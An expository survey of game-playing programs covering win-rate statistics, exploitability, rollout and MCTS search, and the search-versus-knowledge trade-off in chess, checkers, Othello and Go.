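Testing many versions and reporting the best one also inflates the result. If 16 versions of a program are all exactly as strong as the baseline and each plays 1,000 games against it, the best will score about 52.8% on average. There is about a one in three chance that at least one version will have a 95% interval entirely above 50%. Playing new games with the chosen version corrects for this. The problem matters for close results such as those of Cowling and colleagues, who tested 16 combinations of search improvements against the expert. Their best score was 50.5%, which is good evidence of parity but not of an advantage.

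Finally, the results may not form a ranking. Three of the Magic search players formed a cycle. The first decided on one card at a time, the second looked for guessed deck orders in which its decisions mattered, and the third ignored any move that left out a card it could also have played. The first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Cowling and colleagues suggest this happened because the three changes improve the search in different ways, which is plausible. But each pair played only 100 games, and if three equally strong players met in pairs, chance alone would produce a cycle one time in four.

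### Beating an opponent and being hard to exploit

A win rate describes a player's results against particular opponents. *Exploitability* describes its results against the worst opponent it could meet, one who knows its policy and plays the best possible reply. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability = the most an opponent can win on average against the policy − what that opponent would win if both sides played a Nash equilibrium

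In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium policy therefore has an exploitability of zero.

An even result between two players doesn't show that they are equally good. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random with equal probability. On average, it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. But a player who always chooses paper would beat the rock player every round, while nobody can beat the random player on average.

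Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured both qualities with 43 programs, most of them hand-written. Each game lasted 1,000 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss:

| Player | Average score against the 43 programs | Most that any of them won from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random, one third each | 0 | 9 |
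| Greenberg, a contest winner | +288 | 4 |

The random player's true figure in the last column is 0. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the 9 partly to taking the highest of many noisy results, the same effect as choosing the best of 16 versions. The table also shows that the random player, which plays safe and can't lose on average, wins nothing from weak opponents, while Greenberg predicts their moves and wins heavily. But Greenberg's 4 is only a minimum, because an opponent outside the group might do better against it.

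In large games, nobody can calculate the best reply exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced *local best response*, a substitute that takes less computation. It has access to the tested program's probability of taking each action. It starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it gives less weight to hands with which the program would rarely have acted that way. It then chooses the action that wins the most on average, assuming that nobody bets again.

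Local best response can win less than the best possible reply, so its winnings are a lower bound on a player's exploitability. For example, the best reply to a player who calls every bet is to wait for the last card and bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half of all hands, and the bettor wins three quarters of those. With 200 big blinds each, the gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two rounds, it won 49.

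Even a lower bound on a program's worst-case loss can be large. *DeepStack* reports that local best response won between 3.3 and 4.7 big blinds per hand from three programs that had played in recent poker competitions. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. Two of the programs, Slumbot and Act1, had finished within 0.02 big blinds per hand of each other when they met, but local best response won at least 4.0 from Slumbot and 3.3 from Act1.

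Most hand-written players are easy to exploit because they make the same choice whenever a situation recurs. The Magic expert can lose at 3 life by putting both of its blockers in front of one attacker, and an opponent who knew this could plan for it. A search-based player may win partly because of such mistakes and do much worse against an opponent that doesn't make them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed or heuristic baselines can reward brittle players.

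Search-based players have weaknesses too. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a competitive Pokémon player that used a form of MCTS and was competitive with fixed opponents but lost to a local best response. The problem also occurs in games without hidden information, such as Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines MCTS with a learned evaluation and plays far better than any human. But an opponent trained to beat it won 97% of games against a 2022 version, mainly by exploiting its misjudgment of large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that newly trained opponents still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. A human expert repeated the attacks.

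## How simulation improves on fixed rules

A program can play the move its hand-written rules recommend, or it can try each legal move in a simulator, use the rules to choose every player's moves until each simulated game ends, and play the move with the best result. The second method usually produces a stronger player, although it uses no more advice about the game than the first.

In tic-tac-toe, when X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre, the five-rule list makes O take a losing corner. A program that tries every move and uses the same list to finish each game finds a side square that draws, without an added rule for this position.

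### Why the simulating player is at least as good

Let Q(s, a) be the expected result of playing move a in position s and following the rules afterwards, averaged over dice, shuffles and any random choices by the opponents. Let V(s) be the expected result if the rules choose the move in s as well. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, then Q is 0 if O plays a corner and ½ if O plays a side square, and V is 0 because the rules pick a corner.

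The rules' own move is always one of the candidates, so the highest Q in a position can't be lower than V. That settles a single move. For a whole game, replace the rules' moves one turn at a time. A player who picks the best Q on the first turn and obeys the rules afterwards does at least as well as the rules. Now let that player pick the best Q on the second turn too. In every position that can arise there, this is again at least as good as what the rules would have done, so the average can't fall. The same argument applies to the third turn and so on to the end of the game. With s′ for the position at the player's next turn, it looks like this:

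V(s) ≤ best Q(s, a) = average of V(s′) ≤ average of best Q(s′, a′) ≤ … ≤ result of always choosing the best Q

This is the *policy improvement theorem*, which *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) quotes from a standard reinforcement learning textbook. The improvement is strict if play can reach a position where some move has a higher Q than the rules' choice. Otherwise, the rules are already the best possible reply to those opponents.

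The new player is itself a policy, so a programmer can improve it again in the same way. This takes much more computation, because every simulated move then needs simulations of its own. The starting policy can be anything that produces moves, including random play, a neural network or hand-written rules like those researchers have used for the cooperative card game Hanabi.

The theorem does not promise that the new player will be good. Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Wu (1997), in *Rollout Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization*, illustrate this with a person who takes a fixed number of steps to the left or right and pays a cost that depends on the end point. Suppose there are four steps, starting from 0, with these costs:

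| End point | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The rule "always go right" ends at +4, with a cost of 4. The simulating walker first compares a step to the right with a step to the left, each followed by going right all the way. The costs are 4 and 2, so it steps left. Another step to the left would lead to a cost of 6, so the walker goes right from then on and ends with a cost of 2. That is half the original cost, but the best end point has a cost of 1. Reaching it takes four steps to the left, and the simulations favor going right after the first.

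Simulation often adds only a modest amount of computation compared with a full search. *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2010) gives the example of finding an open path from top to bottom of a tree with N levels and randomly blocked branches. A simple rule that follows one path takes time proportional to N. Simulating with that rule takes up to about N times as long, but it also raises the chance of finding a path by a factor proportional to N. Checking the whole tree takes time proportional to N × 2ᴺ.

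### What the guarantee requires

The simulator must apply the game's rules with the right probabilities. If cards are hidden, the player must also average over the possible deals, which creates other problems.

The simulated opponents must play like the real ones. Random playouts favour the losing corner in tic-tac-toe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the corner is the better move against an opponent who plays at random.

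In *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024) describe a program that tries every legal move, uses a strong chess engine to predict the opponent's reply, and uses an engine to evaluate the resulting position. They found that the simulated opponent should be at least as strong as the real one. Otherwise the program may choose a terrible move because the simulated opponent misses the reply that exploits it.

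With Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in both roles, their player never lost to Stockfish itself. At half a second per calculation, it won 8–2 over ten games, with six wins and four draws. At two seconds it won 5.5–4.5, and at five seconds all twenty games were drawn. But it ran two Stockfish calculations for every legal move, while its opponent had the resources of one, so these matches don't show that the extra layer uses computing time better than a longer Stockfish search would.

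The rules also have to be consistent. Bertsekas and colleagues require that if the rules produce a sequence of moves from one position, they produce the rest of that sequence from the next position. A hand-written player that remembers a plan can violate this. Suppose its plan in every position is to make one more preparatory move and then win. A player that simulates these rules could keep finding that preparation leads to a win, prepare again, and never finish. One remedy is to remember the best complete line found so far and follow it unless the player finds a better one.

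Finally, the values of Q must be exact, but in most games with dice or cards, a program can only estimate them from a limited number of playouts.

### When the better move looks worse

Suppose two moves have true win rates of 55% and 50%, and the program runs n playouts of each. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of

√((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50)/n)

When two moves have true win rates near 50% that differ by 5 percentage points, 100 playouts per move give a standard error of 7.1 points for the estimated difference, and the worse move looks better about 24% of the time. With 1,000 playouts per move, the standard error is 2.2 points and the error rate falls to about 1%. Closer moves need many more playouts: for a difference of one point, an error rate of 1% takes about 27,000 playouts per move.

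Having more candidate moves makes picking a weaker one more likely, since any of them can win extra playouts by luck. If one move wins 55% of playouts on average and nine others win 50%, the best move has the highest win rate only about a third of the time with 100 playouts each, and about 92% of the time with 1,000.

Sampling error can make the simulating player worse than the rules it started from. If the rules already choose a move that wins 55% of the time, and the only other candidate wins 50%, reconsidering can only lower the program's win rate. With 100 playouts for each move, the program switches to the worse one about a quarter of the time, which lowers its win rate by 1.2 percentage points on average. To reduce this risk, the program can keep the rules' move unless another one leads by more than chance would explain.

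Using the same dice or shuffled deck for every candidate also helps, for the same reason that tournament organisers play each deal twice. The variance of a difference between two results is

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

so anything that makes the two results rise and fall together reduces the noise. If the correlation is 0.5 and both variances are equal, half as many playouts give the same precision. Yadav, Maliakkal and colleagues (2026), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Simulation-based Planning with Rollouts*, proved that the variance never increases if the simulations share random events only after the point where the candidates stop making different decisions. Sharing them from the start can increase it, but only in cases where the same luck helps one candidate and hurts the other. In their experiments with randomly generated decision problems, both forms of sharing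 beat independent simulations, especially when there were few of them.

### Backgammon with weak and strong starting players

Backgammon is well suited to playouts because nothing is hidden, so the simulator can be exact, and because the dice make an ordinary search tree expand too quickly to look far ahead, as *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Galperin (1994) proposed using playouts to improve a backgammon program's decisions during play. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) tested the idea in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, with starting players that ranged from random to expert.

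A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and the best ones often differ by only 0.01 points per game (a win is worth 1, 2 or 3 points). Tesauro and Galperin estimated that telling them apart takes at least 10,000 playouts per move. They reduced the total to several tens of thousands of playouts per decision by dropping moves that had fallen too far behind or were practically tied with the best move so far. They still had to simulate about a million moves to choose one real move, so they used parallel supercomputers.

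They measured each player on about 800 positions by how many points its choices lost, on average, compared with the best move. The judge was a large set of playouts by TD-Gammon, a neural network that had learned backgammon by playing against itself. The table gives the losses in thousandths of a point per move:

| Starting player | Alone | With playouts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 330 | 131 | 2.5 times |
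| Simple network with added noise (beginner) | 66.5 | 17.5 | 3.8 times |
| Simple network (weak intermediate) | 40 | 12.4 | 3.2 times |
| Simple network with a few expert features | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 times |
| TD-Gammon | 12.0 | 1.8 | 6.6 times |

Playouts helped every player but didn't make the players equal. Random play with playouts still lost about twice as much per move as the beginner did without them, while the beginner with playouts came close to TD-Gammon without them. In full games too, the beginner lost to TD-Gammon by 0.65 points per game on its own but by only 0.02 with playouts, which is within the measurement uncertainty.

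The theorem does not predict how large the improvement will be, and Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by its size. They also noticed that stronger starting players tended to gain proportionally more. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the scores came from TD-Gammon's own playouts.

TD-Gammon was too slow to finish every simulated game, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped its playouts after seven moves and used the network's estimate of the position reached. Stopping early saves time on each playout and reduces the number needed, since fewer dice rolls add less noise, but any systematic error in the estimate remains. Tesauro and Galperin thought the best human players would lose about 5 or 6 thousandths per move on this test, so TD-Gammon with playouts may have been better than any person.

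### From flat Monte Carlo to a tree

*Flat Monte Carlo* search runs playouts from each legal move and compares the average results, without storing any later positions. It has two weaknesses. If it gives every move the same number of playouts, it spends most of them on obviously bad moves. It also compares alternatives only for the first move, and leaves all later moves by both sides to the playout policy. More playouts reduce the noise in the averages but can't correct this second weakness.

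MCTS deals with both problems by storing the positions near the start of the playouts and keeping a record of wins for each move there. The most common version, *UCT* (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), chooses the move with the highest score according to this formula:

score of move j = wⱼ/nⱼ + K × √(ln N / nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of playouts that have gone through move j, wⱼ is how many of them the player choosing the move has won, and N is the number that have gone through the current position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the search has tried less often, and the constant K sets its size. The search tries moves with no playouts first.

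Suppose the program has run ten playouts from a position with three legal moves, and K is 1:

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The eleventh iteration then goes through four steps:

1. *Selection.* The program follows the highest scores down the tree. It picks C, and since the tree contains no replies to C yet, it stops there.
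2. *Expansion.* It adds one of the opponent's replies to C to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* It plays the game out from that new position with the playout policy. Suppose the program wins.
4. *Backpropagation.* It updates every move on the path. C now has one win in two playouts, and the opponent's reply has one loss in one.

The new scores are 1.30 for A, 1.23 for B and 1.59 for C, so the next iteration tries C again. If the program had lost the playout, C's score would have dropped to 1.09 and the program would have tried A next. With K at 0.3, A would have led from the start, with 0.85 to B's 0.60 and C's 0.46.

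The formula uses the opponent's wins on the opponent's turns, which is why X's block in the tic-tac-toe example gets more and more of the playouts. The search improves on the playout policy for both sides at every position in the tree, whereas flat Monte Carlo improves only the first move. The search still depends on the playout policy beyond the edge of the tree.

### Against scripted opponents

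The policy improvement theorem compares a search only with its own playout policy. A search that starts from random play should therefore beat random play, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it will beat somebody else's rules. Researchers have tested this in several modern board and card games that have no established theory of good play.

In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Settlers of Catan*, Szita, Chaslot and Spronck (2010) matched one search player against three copies of the hand-written player from JSettlers, an open-source version of the game. Catan is a board game in which four players collect resources and build settlements, cities and roads. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for the Game of "7 Wonders"*, Robilliard, Fonlupt and Teytaud (2014) matched one search player against two copies of a rule-based player they had written. 7 Wonders is a card game about building a civilisation,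 in which players choose one card at a time and pass the rest of their hand to a neighbour. In *General-Purpose Planning Algorithms in the Card Game Duelyst II*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) played one-on-one matches against the "starter AI" of an online game that combines a deck of cards with fighting units on a 9×5 board.

| Game | Search | Search wins | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catan | MCTS, 1,000 playouts | 27% | 25% |
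| Catan | MCTS, 10,000 playouts | 49% | 25% |
| 7 Wonders | MCTS, 125 playouts | 67.6% | 33.3% |
| 7 Wonders | MCTS, 1,000 playouts | 92.6% | 33.3% |
| Duelyst II | MCTS within one turn | up to 65% | 50% |
| Duelyst II | One greedy playout per action | 68% | 50% |

The Catan results come from only 100 games each, so the true win rate behind the 49% result could be anywhere from about 39% to 59%, but even 39% is far above an equal share of wins. The other results come from 1,000 games each. In Catan, random play won none of its 100 games against JSettlers, so the improvement to equal strength with 1,000 playouts per move came entirely from the search.

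None of the three scripts was a strong player. Szita and colleagues say that an experienced person can easily beat the available Catan programs. The Duelyst II script is meant to teach beginners, and proficient players beat it consistently. It always starts by replacing a card in its hand, even when waiting would be better, and it plays its most expensive card first. It has instructions for most of the cards in the starter decks, so McKenney and Ruml gave both sides one of those decks.

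The 7 Wonders script takes the first option that applies in the first two of the game's three phases:

1. a card that provides two or more types of resource;
2. a resource it lacks;
3. a military card that would give it the lead or a share of it;
4. the civil card worth the most points;
5. a science card;
6. any other card it can play.

In the last phase, the script takes whatever scores the most immediately. It never considers which cards it is passing to a neighbour. Robilliard and colleagues don't report how the script performs against people, so 92.6% is hard to interpret as a measure of skill. Players without MCTS can also do better than this script. In *Towards Human-Competitive Game Playing for Complex Board Games with Genetic Programming*, Robilliard and Fonlupt (2016) evolved 7 Wonders players by varying and selecting programs, and some were competitive with MCTS.

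The searches also used domain knowledge. In Catan, Szita and colleagues started each settlement in the tree with 20 imaginary wins and each city with 10, so that the search would try them early. This made the player considerably stronger, while giving sensible-looking moves more weight in the playouts made it weaker. In 7 Wonders, the playouts discard a card for money only when nothing else is possible. Discarding is always legal and usually poor, and random playouts would otherwise contain many discards. The Duelyst II searches stop at the end of the current turn and judge the position with a hand-written evaluation function, which counts units and their strength and values a general's health at three times that of other units.

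The Duelyst II results also show that a small amount of search can be enough. McKenney and Ruml's programs look for a good sequence of actions within their own turn and never simulate the opponent's. Choosing each action by the evaluation function alone won less than half the games. Trying each action and then finishing the turn greedily, with the best-scoring action at each step, won 68%. Their MCTS did no better, with a three-point difference that is within sampling error. McKenney and Ruml suspect that they set its exploration constant too high. The way the search picks its final move also mattered. With greedy playouts, one version won 65% when it chose the action with the best average value, but 34% when it chose the one it had tried most often.

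These gains took time. The greedy playouts needed an average of 16 seconds per action, in a game that allows people 90 seconds for a whole turn with several actions. A version with seven random playouts per action won about as often as MCTS and took 5 seconds. In 7 Wonders, the computer could run about 1,000 playouts per second in the first phase, so even the largest budget in the table was practical. More playouts kept helping, but less each time. A search with 250 playouts beat one with 125 by 62.0% to 34.5%, while 4,000 against 2,000 gave 53.5% to 46.2%. (The script won the remaining games.)

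Szita and colleagues also simplified Catan. They let players see all cards, and their program traded only with the bank, although its opponents could trade with each other. One of the researchers, an accomplished player, played a few dozen games and found the program harder to beat than JSettlers, but concluded that an expert could still beat it confidently. It built too many roads and too few settlements. A settlement requires four different resources, which often take three or four rounds to collect, and the search apparently didn't look far enough ahead to rate saving for a settlement above building a road immediately.

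Later Catan programs kept the search and tried to address these limits. *Optimizing UCT for Settlers of Catan* notes that the earlier success depended on simplified rules and that most programs at the time rarely beat people. According to McKenney and Ruml, one later player, by Dobre and Lascarides, handles the hidden cards and uses records of past games to learn which types of action to prefer, such as building or trading. It applies these preferences in both the tree and the playouts. *Deep Catan* describes a player that uses a neural network trained with the help of search.

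## Board games with nothing hidden: deeper search or better evaluation

In chess, checkers (draughts) and Othello, programmers could write evaluation functions good enough to search with, so their programs stopped searching after a number of plies instead of playing every game out. The programmers then had to choose whether to use computing time to search one ply deeper or to evaluate each position more carefully. From the late 1970s, researchers tried to measure which improved play more.

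### What another ply costs

Most of these programs use *alpha-beta search*, which finds the same value as minimax but skips positions that can't affect the result. In the earlier minimax example, with three replies to each of the moves A, B and C, the program has a guaranteed 2 from B after searching A and B. The first reply to C scores 1, so C can't be worth more than 1, and the program can skip the other two replies whatever they score.

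The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. In the order above, it looks at seven of the nine positions. If it starts with its own best move and always tries the opponent's best reply first, it needs only five. With b legal moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of final positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For the example, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with 30 moves per position and six plies, it gives 53,999 instead of 729 million, so Shannon's estimate of more than 16 minutes for one move would drop to well under a second.

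Good programs come close to this minimum by trying captures early and reusing the results of shallower searches. They also keep a table of the values of positions they reach by more than one route. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* notes that Mac Hack, a program of the 1960s that could beat most casual players, had such a table.

Even in the best case, each further ply multiplies the work by about the square root of the branching factor on average, or 5.5 in chess. If an evaluation function takes twice as long, the program searches about 0.4 ply less deeply in the same time, because 5.5^0.4 is roughly 2. The program gets weaker unless the knowledge added to the function improves its play by more than the lost depth harms it.

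Two early experiments suggest how much strength a chess program loses when added knowledge slows its search. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports that the program TechMate gained 156 Elo points on average for each doubling of its thinking time, and Zugzwang gained 109 for each doubling of its speed. At those rates, knowledge that halves a program's speed makes up for the loss only if the new version scores at least 65% to 71% against the old one when both search to the same depth.

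### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth can mistake a delay for a rescue. Suppose it is Black's turn in a game of chess, and White is about to capture a trapped bishop worth 3 points. Black also has an undefended pawn that can step forward and attack White's queen. A program that looks three plies ahead compares these lines:

- Black makes an ordinary move, White takes the bishop, and Black makes another ordinary move. Black has lost 3 points.
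- Black pushes the pawn, White's queen takes it, and Black makes an ordinary move. Black has lost 1 point.

In the second line White can't take the bishop at once, because Black would then take the queen, so the program pushes the pawn. But the bishop is still trapped, White takes it on the fourth ply, and Black has lost 4 points instead of 3. Hans Berliner, a chess programmer and world correspondence chess champion, named this the *horizon effect*.

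Looking four plies ahead would fix this example, but the search would fail again if Black had a second pawn to sacrifice. The usual remedy, which Shannon had suggested, is to continue each line through any remaining captures and evaluate only when the position is quiet. This works for the bishop but not for threats that begin with a quiet move.

The developers of Chinook, the checkers program that played the world champion Marion Tinsley for the title in 1992 and 1994, looked for positions where their evaluation function went badly wrong. About half of the errors involved one type of combination, in which a player gives up one piece and then captures two with a double jump. Writing rules for every form of this combination proved extremely difficult because the outcome can depend on 28 of the 32 squares, and searching for it at every position took too long. So they reduced the possibilities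 to 8 million simplified boards, searched each one in advance, and stored the answers as single bits in one megabyte of memory. When a bit showed that the combination worked, the program searched further.

With this table and some simple patterns for two other types of error, the number of major misjudgements fell by about 75%. The table is hard to classify as search or knowledge, because a search produced it but people had to notice the combination and decide which squares mattered.

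### Adding chess knowledge at a fixed depth

To find out what knowledge contributes, a researcher can keep the search depth constant and change only the evaluation. Schaeffer and Marsland (1985), in *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*, did this with their chess program Phoenix. They divided its knowledge into eight routines:

1. tactics;
2. space and mobility;
3. pawn weaknesses;
4. king safety;
5. control of the centre;
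6. pawn structure;
7. incremental scores;
8. a planner.

Every version searched five plies. The first experiment started with a tactics-only version and matched it against seven versions that each had one extra routine. Each later round added the most useful routine from the round before and tested the remaining ones on top of it. The second experiment started with the full program and removed routines. Each match had 20 games, from ten middlegame positions with each side playing both colours. If a game reached the endgame, another strong program, Cray Blitz, evaluated the position and awarded a fraction of a point. The two experiments took 1,120 games and more than six months of computing.

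The tactics-only version was rated 1110. The full program's predicted rating, based on the matches, was 1786, and its actual tournament rating was 1840. Almost half the gain came from space and mobility, which was the simplest routine to write and needed no real expertise. The three largest routines, which contained the most chess advice, brought the three smallest gains.

The routines also depended on one another. Adding the pawn weaknesses routine made little difference to a program that knew almost nothing else, but removing it from the full program weakened play more than removing any other routine. The planner's benefit also showed only when Schaeffer and Marsland removed it. The pawn structure routine seemed to make play worse. When they added it to a program with tactics, mobility and centre control, the new version lost by 8.85 to 11.15, and in the removal experiment Phoenix often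 played better without it. They suggested that the program lacked the more basic concepts that this routine builds on, or that the routine contained a mistake.

That single score is weak evidence, since the uncertainty over 20 games can be as much as 22 percentage points either way. The total gain of 676 points is much stronger evidence. Schaeffer and Marsland estimate that one more ply is worth about 250 points, so the seven routines together were worth about 2.7 plies. Each extra ply multiplies the computing needed by 5.5, so a program without the routines would need about 100 times as much computing to play as well.

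Searching to a fixed depth makes knowledge look more useful than it is, because the slower program gets as much time as it needs. Schaeffer and Marsland noted that a routine's benefit has to be weighed against the running time it adds, but their matches didn't account for that time.

In 1990 Berliner and three colleagues varied both search depth and knowledge. They used the chess machine Hitech and Lotech, a version with part of the knowledge removed. Each program played at every depth from four to nine plies, which gave 12 players, and each pair played 16 games, for a total of 1,056. Hitech was stronger than Lotech at equal depth.

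According to Heinz, Hitech gained an average of 195 points per ply and Lotech 232. If those averages are right, Lotech made up about 185 points between four plies and nine, so deeper search replaced some of the missing knowledge. That would make sense, because an evaluation function partly predicts what a deeper search would find. For example, a rule that penalizes a weak pawn is less useful once the search is deep enough to include the pawn's capture. But the difference between the two averages is based on matches of only 16 games and may be due to chance.

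### Is chess an exception?

In chess, the benefit of searching one more ply did not seem to shrink as the search got deeper, although most people who worked on these programs expected it to. In 1982, Ken Thompson played versions of his machine Belle against each other, with one side searching one ply deeper, and found an average gain of 246 rating points per ply between three and eight plies, with no sign of a decline. Later experiments with other chess programs found gains of about 200 points or a little more. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues summarize the pattern as a score of roughly 80% for the program with the extra ply. The benefit did shrink with depth in Othello and checkers.

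The checkers program Chinook searched at least 19 plies in its 1992 match against Tinsley, which it lost by four wins to two with 33 draws. Tinsley could correctly analyse some positions whose solution lay more than 60 plies ahead. The developers' experiments indicated that searching another ply or two would help little, and that further progress had to come from better knowledge. Checkers programs also have fewer chances to misjudge a position. For example, Chinook had stored the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and its search often reached these positions within a few moves of the start of the game.

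In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) argued that something had hidden the decline in chess, rather than that chess was different. They compared chess, Othello and checkers using a measure they called a "noisy oracle", meaning a source of answers that is sometimes wrong. They found that all three games fitted the same trade-off between search and knowledge by this measure, and concluded that the earlier chess results were misleading.

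Junghanns and colleagues attributed the steady gains to the many errors that chess programs made at depths up to nine plies. Games between two versions of a program were also unusually long, which gave them more chances to make errors. For example, suppose each side makes 40 moves, and an extra ply cuts the chance of a serious mistake on any move from 10% to 7%. Almost every game will then contain several mistakes, and the deeper program will usually make fewer. Now suppose both programs are ten times as reliable, with chances of 1% and 0.7%. The extra ply still removes 30% of the mistakes, but the deeper program scores lower than before because neither side makes a mistake in about half of all games, and those games will probably be drawn.

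Heinz did not accept that Junghanns and colleagues had proved their case. He also objected that all the earlier experiments had too few games. Most matches between neighbouring depths had 16 or 20 games, and the largest had 80. If a program scores 76% over 20 games, its true advantage could be anything from about 50 to 500 Elo points, so a decline from 250 points to 150 would be undetectable.

He therefore ran 14,650 games with Fritz 6, one of the best commercial chess programs of the time. In each match one side searched one ply deeper than the other:

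| Depths | Wins for deeper side | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v. 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 v. 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 v. 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 v. 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 v. 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 v. 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 v. 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 |

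The first four matches had 2,500 or 3,000 games each, and the last three had 1,050 each. The advantage in each of the last four matches is smaller than in either of the first two by more than chance would explain. The only neighbouring rows whose 95% intervals don't overlap are 7 v. 6 and 8 v. 7, so the table shows that the advantage declines but not the exact pattern of the decline.

Most of the decline comes from draws. The deeper side won 81% of the decisive games in the first match, 80% at 9 v. 8, and 75% in the last. This roughly fits Junghanns and colleagues' explanation, except that fewer mistakes should also have reduced the deeper side's losses, which stayed at around 11%.

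Another type of experiment has a program search one position to greater and greater depths and counts how often its preferred move changes. Heinz cites a test of the program Crafty on 347 positions, in which searching one ply deeper still changed the preferred move 15% to 17% of the time at depths between nine and 14 plies. The new move may be only slightly better than the old one, however, or no better at all. Guid and Bratko repeated this kind of test with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. How quickly the changes became rarer with depth depended on how one-sided the position was and on the quality of the program's evaluation function.

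An evaluation function can therefore affect the measured value of search. Darse Billings and Yngvi Björnsson reached a similar conclusion for Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces into one group. They used two strong programs, one designed for fast search and the other for slower, more detailed evaluation. Extra plies again brought diminishing returns, and the results depended on how much knowledge the program had.

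Later chess programs search much deeper, and the gain from each extra ply appears to have kept falling. In tests published on the chess programming site rebel13.nl, Stockfish scored between 50% and 55% with one extra ply at depths near 30. Each match had only 100 games, so the true scores could be up to ten points higher or lower, but that still rules out 80%. Chess probably follows the same pattern as other games, but its programs had to search deeper before the decline showed.

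When an extra ply adds less strength, a slower evaluation function needs a smaller improvement to make up for its lost speed. If searching one ply deeper adds 250 rating points and takes 5.5 times as much computing, an evaluation function that runs at half the speed has to add about 100 points to break even. At 84 points per ply, the value Heinz found at the greatest depth, it has to add only 34, equivalent to scoring 55% at equal depth. So the faster the computer, the more detailed its evaluation can usefully be. Even the designers of Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions per second, said they had concentrated on improving its knowledge before the 1997 match in which it beat Garry Kasparov.

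### Knowledge that takes almost no time

A program gives up less speed for knowledge if it can look the knowledge up. Othello is played on an 8×8 board, and a player who places a disc turns over every line of enemy discs between it and another disc of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. Good players try to hold discs that can't be turned over, such as those in the corners, and to leave the opponent few legal moves.

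Calculating such features separately at every position takes time. Logistello, the program described in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000), looks them up in tables instead. Each of the eight squares along an edge is black, white or empty, so an edge has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, and a table can hold a value for each one. Other tables cover corners, rows, columns and diagonals. To evaluate a position, the program adds up a few dozen stored numbers. It has a separate set of tables for each of 13 stages of the game.

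Buro chose the shapes, but no person could have filled in the roughly 1.2 million values, so he fitted them to several million positions from games that the program had played against itself. An earlier version had already used a statistical method to set its values. Replacing that with a better one improved the program as much as two additional plies or a computer ten times as fast. (These two figures agree with each other, since a tenfold increase for two plies is a factor of about 3.2 per ply, and a typical Othello position has around ten legal moves.)

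In 1997, the Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none on an ordinary PC. It evaluated about 160,000 positions per second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Othello is a simpler game than chess, so we can learn little about the two programs by comparing their speeds.

### Go and the failure of the formula

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19×19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A position has around 250 legal moves, so even in the best case, searching one ply deeper multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about 16.

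Evaluation was a worse problem. Counting pieces gives a fairly good estimate of a chess position, but in Go all stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether the opponent can capture it. Finding this out may require looking dozens of plies ahead, and the answer often depends on other groups nearby. A fast formula is wrong too often, and a careful one leaves hardly any time for search. Searching more positions with a bad formula doesn't help much, because minimax tends to pick a line whose final position the formula overrates.

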